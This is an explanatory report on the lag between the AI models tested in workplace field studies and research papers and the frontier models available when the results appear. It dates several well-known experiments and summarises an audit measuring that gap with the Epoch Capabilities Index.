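# The lag between the AI models tested in field studies and the frontier

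## What does it mean for a study to lag behind the AI frontier?

Researchers measure how much artificial intelligence (AI) helps people at work by running experiments or analyzing workplace records, which takes months or years. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, so by the time readers see the results, better models than the one tested are usually available. Economists, forecasters, journalists and officials use these results to judge how fast AI is improving, and the age of the tested model may distort their conclusions.

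In July 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced software developers 19% slower. The measurement may be sound, but it doesn't show whether developers using the tools of July 2026 work slower, faster or at the same pace. An official who reads the figure in July 2026 and concludes that AI slows good programmers down is applying a result about older tools to current ones.

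METR's experiment was a *field study*, which measures AI's effect on people doing real or realistic work, either by experiment or from workplace records. Specifically, it was a *randomised controlled trial*, in which chance decides which people or tasks get the AI. A *frontier model* is the most capable AI model publicly available at a given date, which excludes models that companies keep private. In November 2026 this was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on the 9th, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra close to it in capability. A study's *model vintage* is the release date of the model it tested, and its *vintage lag* is the time between that release and when the result is published or read.

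### Five dates

A study's lag can differ by a year or more depending on whether we measure it when the study is published or when it is read. Five dates matter for any field study: the model's release, the data collection period, the first working paper (the draft that many researchers circulate before peer review), journal publication, and the day somebody reads the study. Here are those dates for an invented trial.

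| Event | Date | Months since the model came out |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases the model | October 2024 | 0 |
| Researchers collect their data | April 2025 | 6 |
| The working paper appears | December 2025 | 14 |
| A journal publishes the article | August 2026 | 22 |
| An official reads it | December 2026 | 26 |

The model was six months old when the researchers tested it and 12 months old when the working paper came out, which was the first day outsiders could have known the result. It was 22 months old when the journal published the study, and 26 months old by the time the study reached the official. A reported lag is therefore hard to interpret without the two dates it was measured between.

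Real audits of the literature differ in this way. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measures the time from the release of the newest model a paper names to the paper's publication, which averaged about eighteen months by mid-2026. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares the tested model with the best one available when the test was run. For the invented trial, the medical audit's method would give 22 months, while *Frontier Lag* would compare the trial's model with the best one available at month six. Neither would include the official's last four months. The date of data collection is also the hardest of the five to find. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full stated it, and they had to estimate it for the rest.

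### Older model, cheaper tier, weaker configuration

A study can lag behind the frontier even on the day researchers run it, because AI systems differ in more than age.

In the simplest case, a study tests an older model. Suppose a company gives its customer-service staff GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the study's results come out in the autumn of 2025, when GPT-5 is already available.

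A study can also lag in *model tier*, a model's place in its maker's range, from small and cheap to large and expensive. If researchers test GPT-4o mini because it costs less per query when GPT-4o is available, their study is a tier behind no matter how quickly they publish it.

*Configuration* means how someone ran the model: the prompts, the tools, and whether it was in a reasoning mode, where it works through a problem at length before it answers. A programmer who pastes code into a chat window gets much weaker help than one whose assistant can open the project's files and run its tests, even if both use the same model.

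*Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, draws nearly the same distinctions, except that its third category is whether a paper describes its configuration. A paper that doesn't may still have used a good configuration. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts state whether it was on.

These shortfalls can compound. If nine separate weaknesses each leave 90% of what the best set-up could do, together they leave about 39% (0.9⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor give an illustrative example, using comparisons from a coding benchmark, in which about 12% is left. That figure deserves little weight because the calculation treats the weaknesses as independent, although a model with more time to think can make up for some missing tools, and because several of the comparisons behind it change the model along with the setting.

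Trailing the frontier is not necessarily a fault. If a hospital has bought a cheap model without web search, a trial of that model is the right evidence about that hospital. As Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." The problem arises when a reader applies the result to a different system.

### Two yardsticks

A reader would want to know the *capability gap*, which is the difference in measured ability between the tested model and the frontier model at a stated date. The number of months is a poor measure of how much a study has missed, because models can improve a lot or only a little in a year.

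The research group Epoch AI publishes a scale that helps with this, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score per model. To get a score, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks from a pool of more than three dozen. No model has been tested on all of them, but enough models share benchmarks that Epoch can estimate which benchmarks are harder and which models are stronger. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Scores are therefore meaningful only in comparison with each other, and a difference of 20 points is the distance between those two models.

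In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score rises by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Among models without reasoning, the rate had been 6 points a year. By November 2026 the best score had reached 174, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's figures. If the invented trial started with a frontier model, then on the 14-point trend the frontier would have moved about 7 points ahead of that model by the time of data collection, 16 by the working paper, 26 by the journal article and 30 by the day the official read it.

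On the same index, GPT-5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4o scores only 2 points higher than GPT-4o mini, well inside the margin of error, so a cheaper tier is not always much less capable. But the gap can be large. GPT-5.5 Instant came out in May 2026, twelve days after GPT-5.5, and scores 15 points lower, roughly where Epoch's trend line for the best models stood in February 2025. Researchers who tested it in its first week would have been using a new model that was more than a year behind the frontier in ability.

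The ECI does not account for how a study configured its model. According to the news site Aigazine, Epoch takes each model's strongest result across all settings, so a trial that ran a strong model with poor settings still gets the strong model's score.

Epoch re-estimates its scores as results come in, so subtracting a score in one edition from a score in another is unreliable. GPT-4, for example, has a score of 126 in the September 2026 data and 122 in Globaia's later chart. A single overall score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. For a trial with programmers, the software score is probably the one to use.

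METR's *time horizon* is easier to picture. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time without help. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance of success follows

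p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where *a* and *b* are numbers that METR estimates for each model. Longer tasks have lower odds, and the chance is exactly one half where log *t* = *a*/*b*. That value of *t* is the time horizon.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take humans around 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have since improved rapidly at skills that matter for AI research and have become harder to measure.

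The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes much faster. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who knew the code would need less. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything that takes a person two hours. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark.

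Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The trend across models is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while an error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Equal proportional increases in horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

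The ECI is generally better for measuring a capability gap because it covers far more models. The time horizon gives a better sense of what the gap might mean in practice, at least for software work.

### Why outsiders rely on field studies

Field studies are still worth waiting for, even though these yardsticks are much more current, because neither yardstick measures people at work. Both measure what a model can do with a well-defined problem, but an employer or a finance ministry wants to know whether people get more done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the ECI on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

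A randomised trial can also identify a cause. Workers who choose to use AI may be keener than their colleagues, or may save it for tasks where they expect it to do well. Comparing them with everyone else produces a *selection effect*, a distortion that occurs because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. When workers are given the AI at random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a large enough difference in their output must come from the AI.

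An *outsider*, someone who judges AI progress mainly from published evidence, has good reasons to trust field studies over benchmark charts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Each comparison matches model with model, so outdated models cannot explain these differences. The lag therefore accounts for at most part of the gap between benchmark results and real work.

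A lagging study can still mislead, mostly because details are lost as people repeat its result. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, whose abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads the headline reasonably concludes that AI cannot diagnose. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their collection similarly draw conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models.

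The doctor is not necessarily too pessimistic. The best model available at the time might have failed too; Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies and do not guess whether it would have. The doctor may also know that AI moves quickly and already discount old results, perhaps too heavily. The lag biases a reader only to the extent that a newer model would have changed the result and the reader has not allowed for that. In practice, does the lag leave outsiders too pessimistic about what AI does for people at work, and if so, by how much?

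## Where does the delay build up in a field experiment?

Delay builds up at every stage of a field experiment, from choosing the tool to citing the result, though some stages add much more than others. Economics journals are slow to review papers, but in some of the best-known experiments on AI at work, the tested model was already two or three years old when the first draft appeared, before peer review began.

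### Before the first participant

Researchers who run their own experiment can pick a new tool and start quickly. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) tested ChatGPT on writing tasks such as press releases and short reports. They began in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They recruited professionals through an online survey platform, so they had no employer to negotiate with.

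Researchers studying AI inside companies may not choose the tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies wanted to decide whether to adopt Copilot, and the trials were "driven by business considerations at these companies rather than research goals". According to MIT Sloan, Demirer emphasised that the companies designed and ran the experiments, while the academics analysed the data. The academics therefore had no chance to ask for a newer model.

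Researchers rarely publish the dates of their agreements with employers, so it is hard to find out how long these agreements take. An agreement can also fall through. In *msft accenture and f100 swe walk into a bar*, the blogger jsr6720 highlights a passage about an experiment that Accenture abandoned after a layoff affected 42% of the participants.

Dates for ethics approval are scarce too. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), which tested Copilot with freelance programmers, reports that Microsoft's ethics board gave approval before recruitment began, but not how long approval took. Registration means entering a study in a public registry, ideally before the data exist. It can't have delayed the three company trials, because Peng (2024) registered them, under the title *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, on 7 October 2024,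 ten months after the last one ended.

The choice of model is final by the end of data collection at the latest, but in an experiment with set tasks it can be final much earlier. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants data science problems outside their skills. The team designed the problems so that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, could help with them but couldn't solve them alone. They had more or less committed to GPT-4 by the time the problems were ready, because a stronger model might have solved them outright and the team would have had to write new ones.

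In a workplace rollout, the model can change while the study is running. Cui and colleagues describe their subject as Copilot as it existed in 2022 and 2023, which is a product over a period rather than a single model. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a customer-support tool that an AI company had built on OpenAI's GPT-3. They note that workers who got access later may have had a different version. Any single release date for the model is therefore approximate in studies like these.

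### Recruitment and data collection

Collecting data can be quick. Peng and colleagues took about five weeks, from 15 May to 20 June 2022. They sent 166 offers through a freelancing site, 95 programmers accepted, and 70 finished the task of writing a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Noy and Zhang needed less than four weeks for 453 people, who each did two 20- to 30-minute tasks. Follow-up surveys two weeks and two months later added some time, but the main result didn't depend on them.

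Workplaces are slower, mostly for mundane reasons. At the firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, each customer-support worker had to attend a three-hour training session before using the tool. Two employees of the AI company gave all the sessions on top of other full-time duties. The firm had also capped the number of workers whose access it would pay for. The share of the average team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021.

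The slow rollout let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers who had the tool with teammates who were still waiting for it. They found that the tool raised the number of issues a worker resolved per hour by 15%. If the firm had given everyone the tool on the same day, the study would have lost its comparison group, so some of the delay in a staggered rollout is necessary to measure the tool's effect.

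The delay in the Microsoft trial was more wasteful, because the two groups differed substantially in their use of Copilot for only about two of the trial's roughly eight months. The trial started in September 2022, and only 8.5% of the programmers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminder emails in February 2023, which raised the share to 42.5% within two weeks. By then programmers in the control group had heard about AI assistants and wanted one too, and in April the company ended the trial early and gave them access.

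This also made the result less precise. Cui and colleagues had to pool 4,867 programmers from all three companies to estimate that Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

### From raw data to a first draft

Grading probably wasn't the slow part of these experiments. Peng and colleagues had almost none to do, because a program ran twelve automatic checks on each web server and recorded the time. Their preprint, a working paper posted online, still came out eight months after the last programmer finished. Noy and Zhang had three experienced professionals grade every piece of writing, about 2,700 grades in all, and a draft was circulating in March 2023, within weeks of the last session.

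For company data the wait can be far longer. The rollout that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied was largely over by early 2021, but the first draft is dated 23 April 2023, more than two years later. That is the longest wait for a first draft in any of these experiments. Getting the data and analyzing the text of 3 million customer chats presumably took some of that time, but the published dates don't show how long each took. Cui and colleagues were quicker. They tracked the programmers' output until April 2024, and jsr6720 cites a draft dated 5 September 2024, five months later.

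Researchers may also choose to delay publication. Economist Berk Özler writes in the World Bank's *The long slog of publishing in economics* that some researchers who could write up two-year results wait for the five-year follow-up. That may be sensible for a study of schooling, but an AI product will probably have changed several times by then.

### What journals add

Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, measured how long leading journals take to publish articles. For economics, they used four of the "top five" journals and the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. The figures below are in months, for articles published in 2020.

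| Journals | Submission to acceptance, mean | Submission to acceptance, median | Submission to publication, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading economics journals | 26.4 | 22 | 34.3 |
| Three in political science and psychology | 14.4 | 13 | 23.0 |
| *Nature* and *PNAS* | 7.2 | 6 | 9.4 |

The slowest tenth of the economics articles took 50 months or more to be accepted. Acceptance times hadn't improved since 2012–13, when the mean was 24.7 months. Hadavand and colleagues' own paper also took a long time to appear. It was forthcoming in June 2022 and was published in the journal's first issue of 2024.

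Editors and referees account for less than half of the time to acceptance. Hadavand and colleagues had detailed records for 241 articles from three of the top five journals. On average, an article spent about 10 months with the journal and 12 with its authors for revision. More than half of the first revisions took over six months, and a quarter took over a year.

The averages could understate or overstate the delay. They leave out time spent at journals that rejected the article first, which can be long. But many journals now put an article online within weeks of accepting it, so the time to acceptance is usually the better guide to when people can read the final version.

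Publication times at other outlets vary a lot. *AER: Insights*, a newer economics journal for short papers, accepted articles in four months on average in 2020 and 2021. *Skill Deprioritization* (Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generative AI, was accepted by *Management Science* after nine months and appeared online five months later.

Even a study that doesn't have to recruit or train participants can take over a year to publish. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* (Wei, 2025) tested five models on 150 multiple-choice questions in late 2023. The hospital's ethics board waived the need for approval, but the article still came out about thirteen months after the test, in January 2025. Wei lists the publication delay as a limitation because several new versions of Claude had come out in the meantime.

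### How much working papers save

Many economists release "working" versions of their papers because publication takes so long, according to a study by Lusher, Yang and Carrell quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Slow economists, crowding each other out* (2021). Authors often present a draft at conferences for a while before submitting it, according to Özler, so the draft can precede the journal version by more than the review time.

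Brynjolfsson and colleagues posted *Generative AI at Work* on 24 April 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2025. Readers of the draft had nearly the same result two years earlier. The original abstract reports a productivity gain of 14%, and the November 2024 version reports 15%.

The paper by Cui and colleagues, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, changed even less between its June 2025 draft and its publication in *Management Science*. The estimate is still 26.08%. The published abstract adds a useful warning that results vary across the three experiments, but that was hardly a reason to ignore the draft.

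Two papers can't show that drafts are reliable in general, especially since both survived review. Hadavand and colleagues also doubt that working papers solve the problem. Universities and the media give them less weight because nobody has reviewed them, and there are so many that it is difficult to keep up. Journalists often ask whether a study has passed peer review. An official who waits for peer review will read studies of AI tools two years later than one who accepts drafts.

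### Six experiments, dated

The table below dates the five workplace experiments discussed so far and a sixth, which tested GPT-4 with consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) dates the BCG draft to September 2023, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025), a review of 45 studies, gives the year of the draft for the experiment by Wiles and colleagues.

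| Experiment | Tested model | Model's release | Data collection | Working paper | Journal publication | Frontier model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, programming | Codex, in GitHub Copilot | Jun 2021 (preview) | May–Jun 2022 | Feb 2023 | Preprint only | GPT-3.5 (at preprint) |
| Noy and Zhang, writing | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | Nov 2022 | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar 2023 | Jul 2023 | GPT-4 |
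| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | GPT-3, in a company tool | Jun 2020 | Aug 2020–early 2021 | Apr 2023 | May 2025 | o3 |
| Cui and colleagues, programming | GitHub Copilot of 2022–23 | Jun 2021 (preview), Jun 2022 (general) | Sep 2022–Dec 2023 | Sep 2024 | After Jun 2025 | o3 or newer |
| Wiles and colleagues, data science | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | By 2024 | 2024 | Revised draft, 2026 | GPT-4 Turbo to o1 (at 2024 draft) |
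| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consulting | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Mar–Sep 2023 | Sep 2023 | Mar 2026 | A successor to GPT-5 |

The next table gives the time between these dates in months. The counts run from calendar month to calendar month, so any of them can be off by one. GitHub opened a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and released it to everyone a year later, so the table gives two counts for Cui and colleagues, first from general release and then from the preview.

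| Experiment | Model's age at the start | Collecting data | Analysis and writing | Lag at working paper | Working paper to journal | Lag at journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 11 | 1 | 8 | 20 | – | – |
| Noy and Zhang | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2 | About 7 | About 25 | 34 | 25 | 59 |
| Cui and colleagues | 3 or 15 | 15 | 9 | 27 or 39 | At least 9 | At least 36 or 48 |
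| Wiles and colleagues | – | – | – | 10 to 21 | – | – |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | – | – | – | 6 | 30 | 36 |

The working papers came out between 4 months and about 3 years after the release of the model they tested. The two studies of people doing their ordinary jobs, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, have the longest lags. The other four gave people set tasks, and each had a draft out within 21 months of the model's release. With only six studies, this could be a coincidence, but a plausible reason is that companies roll out tools at their own pace and outside researchers often get the data late.

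The age of the model at the start of a study explains less of the lag than one might expect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had the longest lag at publication, even though the firm began its pilot only two months after GPT-3 came out. The delay built up during the two years between the rollout and the draft.

Peer review accounts for at most half of the total lag for Noy and Zhang, 42% for Brynjolfsson and colleagues and 83% for the BCG experiment, the three experiments with firm dates for both the draft and the journal article. These figures are the share of the lag that fell between the two dates, which also includes the authors' own revisions and any time before they submitted. The journal received the BCG manuscript on 18 December 2025 and accepted it 40 days later. Most of the 30 months had passed by then, perhaps in earlier rounds of review or at other journals.

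The lag is between 4 and 39 months for people who read drafts, since they don't wait for peer review. Peer review can add a few months to two and a half years for those who wait for the journal version. METR kept its lag short by reporting its result on early-2025 tools in July 2025, without waiting for a journal.

These six studies are unlikely to be typical, because they are famous and the early ones benefited from wide interest in a new subject. Still, the eighteen-month average that Bin Tareaf and colleagues found for medical papers falls well within their range.

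### Are studies "one or two generations behind"?

Research on AI at work is often said to run one or two generations behind the technology, which is about right for the slower drafts if a generation means a step in OpenAI's numbering and GPT-3.5 counts as a step. Brynjolfsson and colleagues were two steps behind when they released their draft on GPT-3, because GPT-4 had been out for a month. Cui and colleagues were also about two steps behind, because Codex was a descendant of GPT-3 and the best models by September 2024 were somewhat stronger than GPT-4. Peng and colleagues were one step behind.

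The quicker drafts tested models that were still at the frontier when the drafts appeared. Noy and Zhang's draft came out before GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 was still the frontier model when the BCG draft appeared. The draft by Wiles and colleagues is a borderline case, since newer versions of GPT-4 came out during 2024 and a reasoning model, o1, arrived late in the year.

Journal articles are often more than one step behind the frontier when they are published. Noy and Zhang's article in *Science* was one step behind. The GPT-3 study in the May 2025 issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* was at least three steps behind, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning models had since come out. The BCG article, which tested GPT-4, was at least two steps behind, because it appeared after the reasoning models and GPT-5.

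Model generations are also a poor unit for measuring the lag, because the steps between them differ so much in size. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model of June 2024, scores only 4 points higher than GPT-4, which was then 15 months old. GPT-5 came out 14 months later and scores another 20 points higher. For a study of GPT-4, the lag therefore about doubled between the summers of 2024 and 2025, while the gap in scores grew from 4 points to 24.

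### Citation

The lag keeps growing after publication, because other authors build on the result. Coupé and Wu give the example of a well-known 2024 forecast of AI's effect on the economy by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He took the average effect from two studies, one by Noy and Zhang and one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and multiplied it by the share of jobs exposed to generative AI. The average effect was 0.27 and the share was 0.57, which gave 0.154, or an average cost saving of about 15%. His estimate for the coming years therefore rested on GPT-3.5, which was over a year old, and GPT-3, which was about four years old.

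Acemoglu had few other studies to choose from. Briggs and Kodnani made a similar forecast of economic growth in 2023 using studies of AI that wasn't generative.

By May 2025, Coupé and Wu had combined more than 1,000 estimates from 45 studies and put the average gain on a task at about 17%. A review can only start once the studies exist, so it adds its own delay to theirs. It can also make the age of the models harder to see. Coupé and Wu sort the studies by product, and 23 of the 45 tested ChatGPT, which offered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o within eighteen months. Anyone who quotes the 17% in December 2026 adds another 19 months to the lag each study already had.

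## How far behind the frontier are the models in published studies?

The six experiments in the previous section are too few and too famous to show how far published studies usually lag the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of papers. In its September 2026 version, the median paper tested a model about 10 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace. That figure depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state, and the true gap at testing could be as small as 3 or 4 points.

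### How the audit measures the gap

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with "large language model" or a name such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama in the title. Of the 112,303 records they found, they kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result, such as the share of questions it answered correctly. About a third of these papers are about medicine. The others cover programming, law, education, scientific reasoning and a large mix of other subjects.

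Each paper needs one main model. If the researchers tested several, the audit uses the one with the highest ECI score. The gap is then

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the paper's main model.

For example, in the April 2026 edition of the index, which the audit uses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142 and GPT-5 scores 150. If a team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet when GPT-5 was the best model available, the gap would be 8 points. The gap would be zero if the team tested GPT-5 instead.

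Gringras and Salahshoor use a paper's test date if it states one. Otherwise, they assume the test took place 180 days before publication, roughly the median time between submission and publication in these fields. If the model came out after that assumed date, they use its release date instead. They could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers. Nearly all the others tested only models that have no ECI score.

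### The size of the gap

The median gap is 10.45 points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The main model was the frontier model in 17.2% of the papers, while a tenth had a gap of more than 23 points. The table converts the gaps into months at 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured for the best models since September 2024.

| Position among the 12,668 papers | Gap in ECI points | Months at 14 points a year |
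|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter, up to | 1.12 | 1 |
| Median | 10.45 | 9 |
| Furthest quarter, from | 16.72 | 14 |
| Furthest tenth, from | 23.37 | 20 |

The audit's abstract gives slightly different numbers, a median of 10.85 points for 12,312 papers. These probably come from an earlier analysis, since the results section and the conclusion both give a median of 10.45.

The conversion to months is rough, partly because the frontier hasn't moved at a steady pace. In another analysis, Epoch AI put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it, and the audit includes papers from both periods. A gap of 10.45 points equals about 16 months at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one. Over the period the audit covers, the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, which gives 10 months.

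The other reason is that a new model can be well behind the frontier, as GPT-5.5 Instant was. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the audit uses came out in June 2023, three months after GPT-4, and scores 12.63 points lower. The conversion turns this gap into a lag of 11 months, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo is the newer model. This is common, since 10.5% of the papers have a gap of exactly 12.63 points, nearly all because they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the frontier model. Nine months is therefore how long the frontier takes to cover the median gap at the recent pace, rather than the typical age of a tested model.

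Many of these researchers could have used a stronger model from the same company. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers whose main model had a better sibling, meaning a higher-scoring model from the same family that was already available and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. The median gap was again 12.63 points. However, 2,588 of these papers involve the pairing of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which qualifies only because the audit's dates put the two models exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, which excludes the pair and lowers the median gap to 8.54 points. On the Artificial Analysis intelligence index, which also combines several benchmarks, the median gap is zero. The audit therefore shows that researchers often tested a lower tier, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much weaker those models were.

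### When a paper only says "ChatGPT"

In 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the main model was GPT-3.5 or an older model. Their median gap was 29 points, and they make up nearly half of the tenth of papers furthest behind the frontier in the table above.

Most of these cases rest on an assumption, though, because only 207 of the 995 papers name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others mention only "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo whatever the year. That is doubtful for a paper from 2025, because ChatGPT had been running GPT-4o for some time by then. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead matched "ChatGPT" to the model it was likely to be running at the time, the median gap for the whole collection fell from 10.45 to 9.01. Other ways of handling these papers brought it as low as 2.21.

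The audit treats the strongest model in each paper as the main one, which makes the gap look smaller. A study that mostly concerns GPT-3.5 and adds GPT-4 for comparison counts as a study of GPT-4. If the audit used the model furthest behind in each paper, the median gap would be 14.01. When two people read a sample of the papers and chose the main model themselves, the median was 12.63, compared with 9.75 under the audit's rule, though each figure comes from fewer than 200 papers.

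These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. A median gap of "about 10 points" is a fair summary of the result from the audit's main method, but the second decimal place means very little.

### Why the gap is growing

The gap grows by 4.07 points with each year of publication (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45), and it widened in every field that Gringras and Salahshoor looked at. The tested models are improving too. If the frontier rose by 12.5 points a year and the gap by about 4, the tested models improved by about 8 points a year, or two thirds as fast as the frontier.

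The most common main models show how slowly researchers switch.

| Year of publication | Most common main model | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (713 papers) | GPT-4 (581) |
| 2024 | GPT-4 (1,354) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (894) |
| 2025 | GPT-4o (1,199) | GPT-4 (1,148) |
| 2026, to April | GPT-4o (258) | GPT-4 (206) |

GPT-4 was still the most common main model in the third quarter of 2025, when it was more than two years old and GPT-5 had already come out. GPT-4o then replaced it and was still the most common in the first quarter of 2026, nearly two years after its release. Even so, the 258 papers on GPT-4o are only about 7% of the papers from 2026, because researchers now spread their tests over many more models.

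The gap can grow even if researchers aren't getting slower. If they always tested models nine months behind the frontier, they would trail it by 6 points when it moves at 8 points a year and by about 11 when it moves at 15. The speed-up in 2024 would therefore have added about 5 points to the gap. At 4.07 points a year, the gap grew by about 12 points in three years, so by this rough estimate the faster frontier explains less than half of the growth. Gringras and Salahshoor mention publication delays and the cost of access to newer models as possible causes, but don't estimate how much either contributes.

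The trend is more robust than the size of the gap. It stays positive under every assumption about test dates that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, although the lowest estimate is only 1.83 points a year. It also stays positive on two other scales, one of which ranks models by people's votes in blind comparisons.

### Before or after the test?

The model in a paper can be behind the frontier because the researchers chose an older or weaker one, or because better models came out while they were writing and waiting for publication. Faster journals would help only with the second problem. How much each contributes depends on the test date, so the next table shows how the median gap changes with the assumed test date. The first three rows use the stated date for papers that give one.

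| Assumed date of the test | Median gap on that date |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication (main method) | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Stated dates only (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The first row compares the tested model with the best one available when the paper came out, so it is close to the gap a reader faces on publication day. Suppose the tested model is about 15 points behind on that day. If the researchers ran their test half a year earlier, the model was already roughly 10 points behind at the time, and the frontier advanced another 4 or 5 points before publication. If they ran it a year earlier, the model was only about 4 points behind at the time, and the frontier advanced another 11.

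These subtractions are only a guide. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against reading the rows as a breakdown of the delay within a single paper, since each row covers a slightly different set of papers, and a difference between two medians may not match the delay in any particular paper. But the rows do show that the same papers can support either the view that researchers mostly start with models already well behind the frontier or the quite different view that they start fairly close to it and fall behind while they wait.

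The papers that state their test date fit the second account better. Their median gap is 3.52 points, or about three months at the recent pace, and at least a quarter of them tested the frontier model. That gap is very close to the 3.83 points in the row above, as we would expect if researchers typically ran their tests about a year before publication. Wei's radiology study, for example, was published thirteen months after its test.

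Researchers who report their test dates may be unusual in other ways, though. They may be more careful in general, including in their choice of model. They also come disproportionately from medicine, where 28% of the papers with a readable full text give a test date, compared with 5% in programming. The papers with a readable full text also skew towards 2023 and 2024, when the gap was smaller than it is now. For the collection as a whole, the median gap on the day of the test is probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points.

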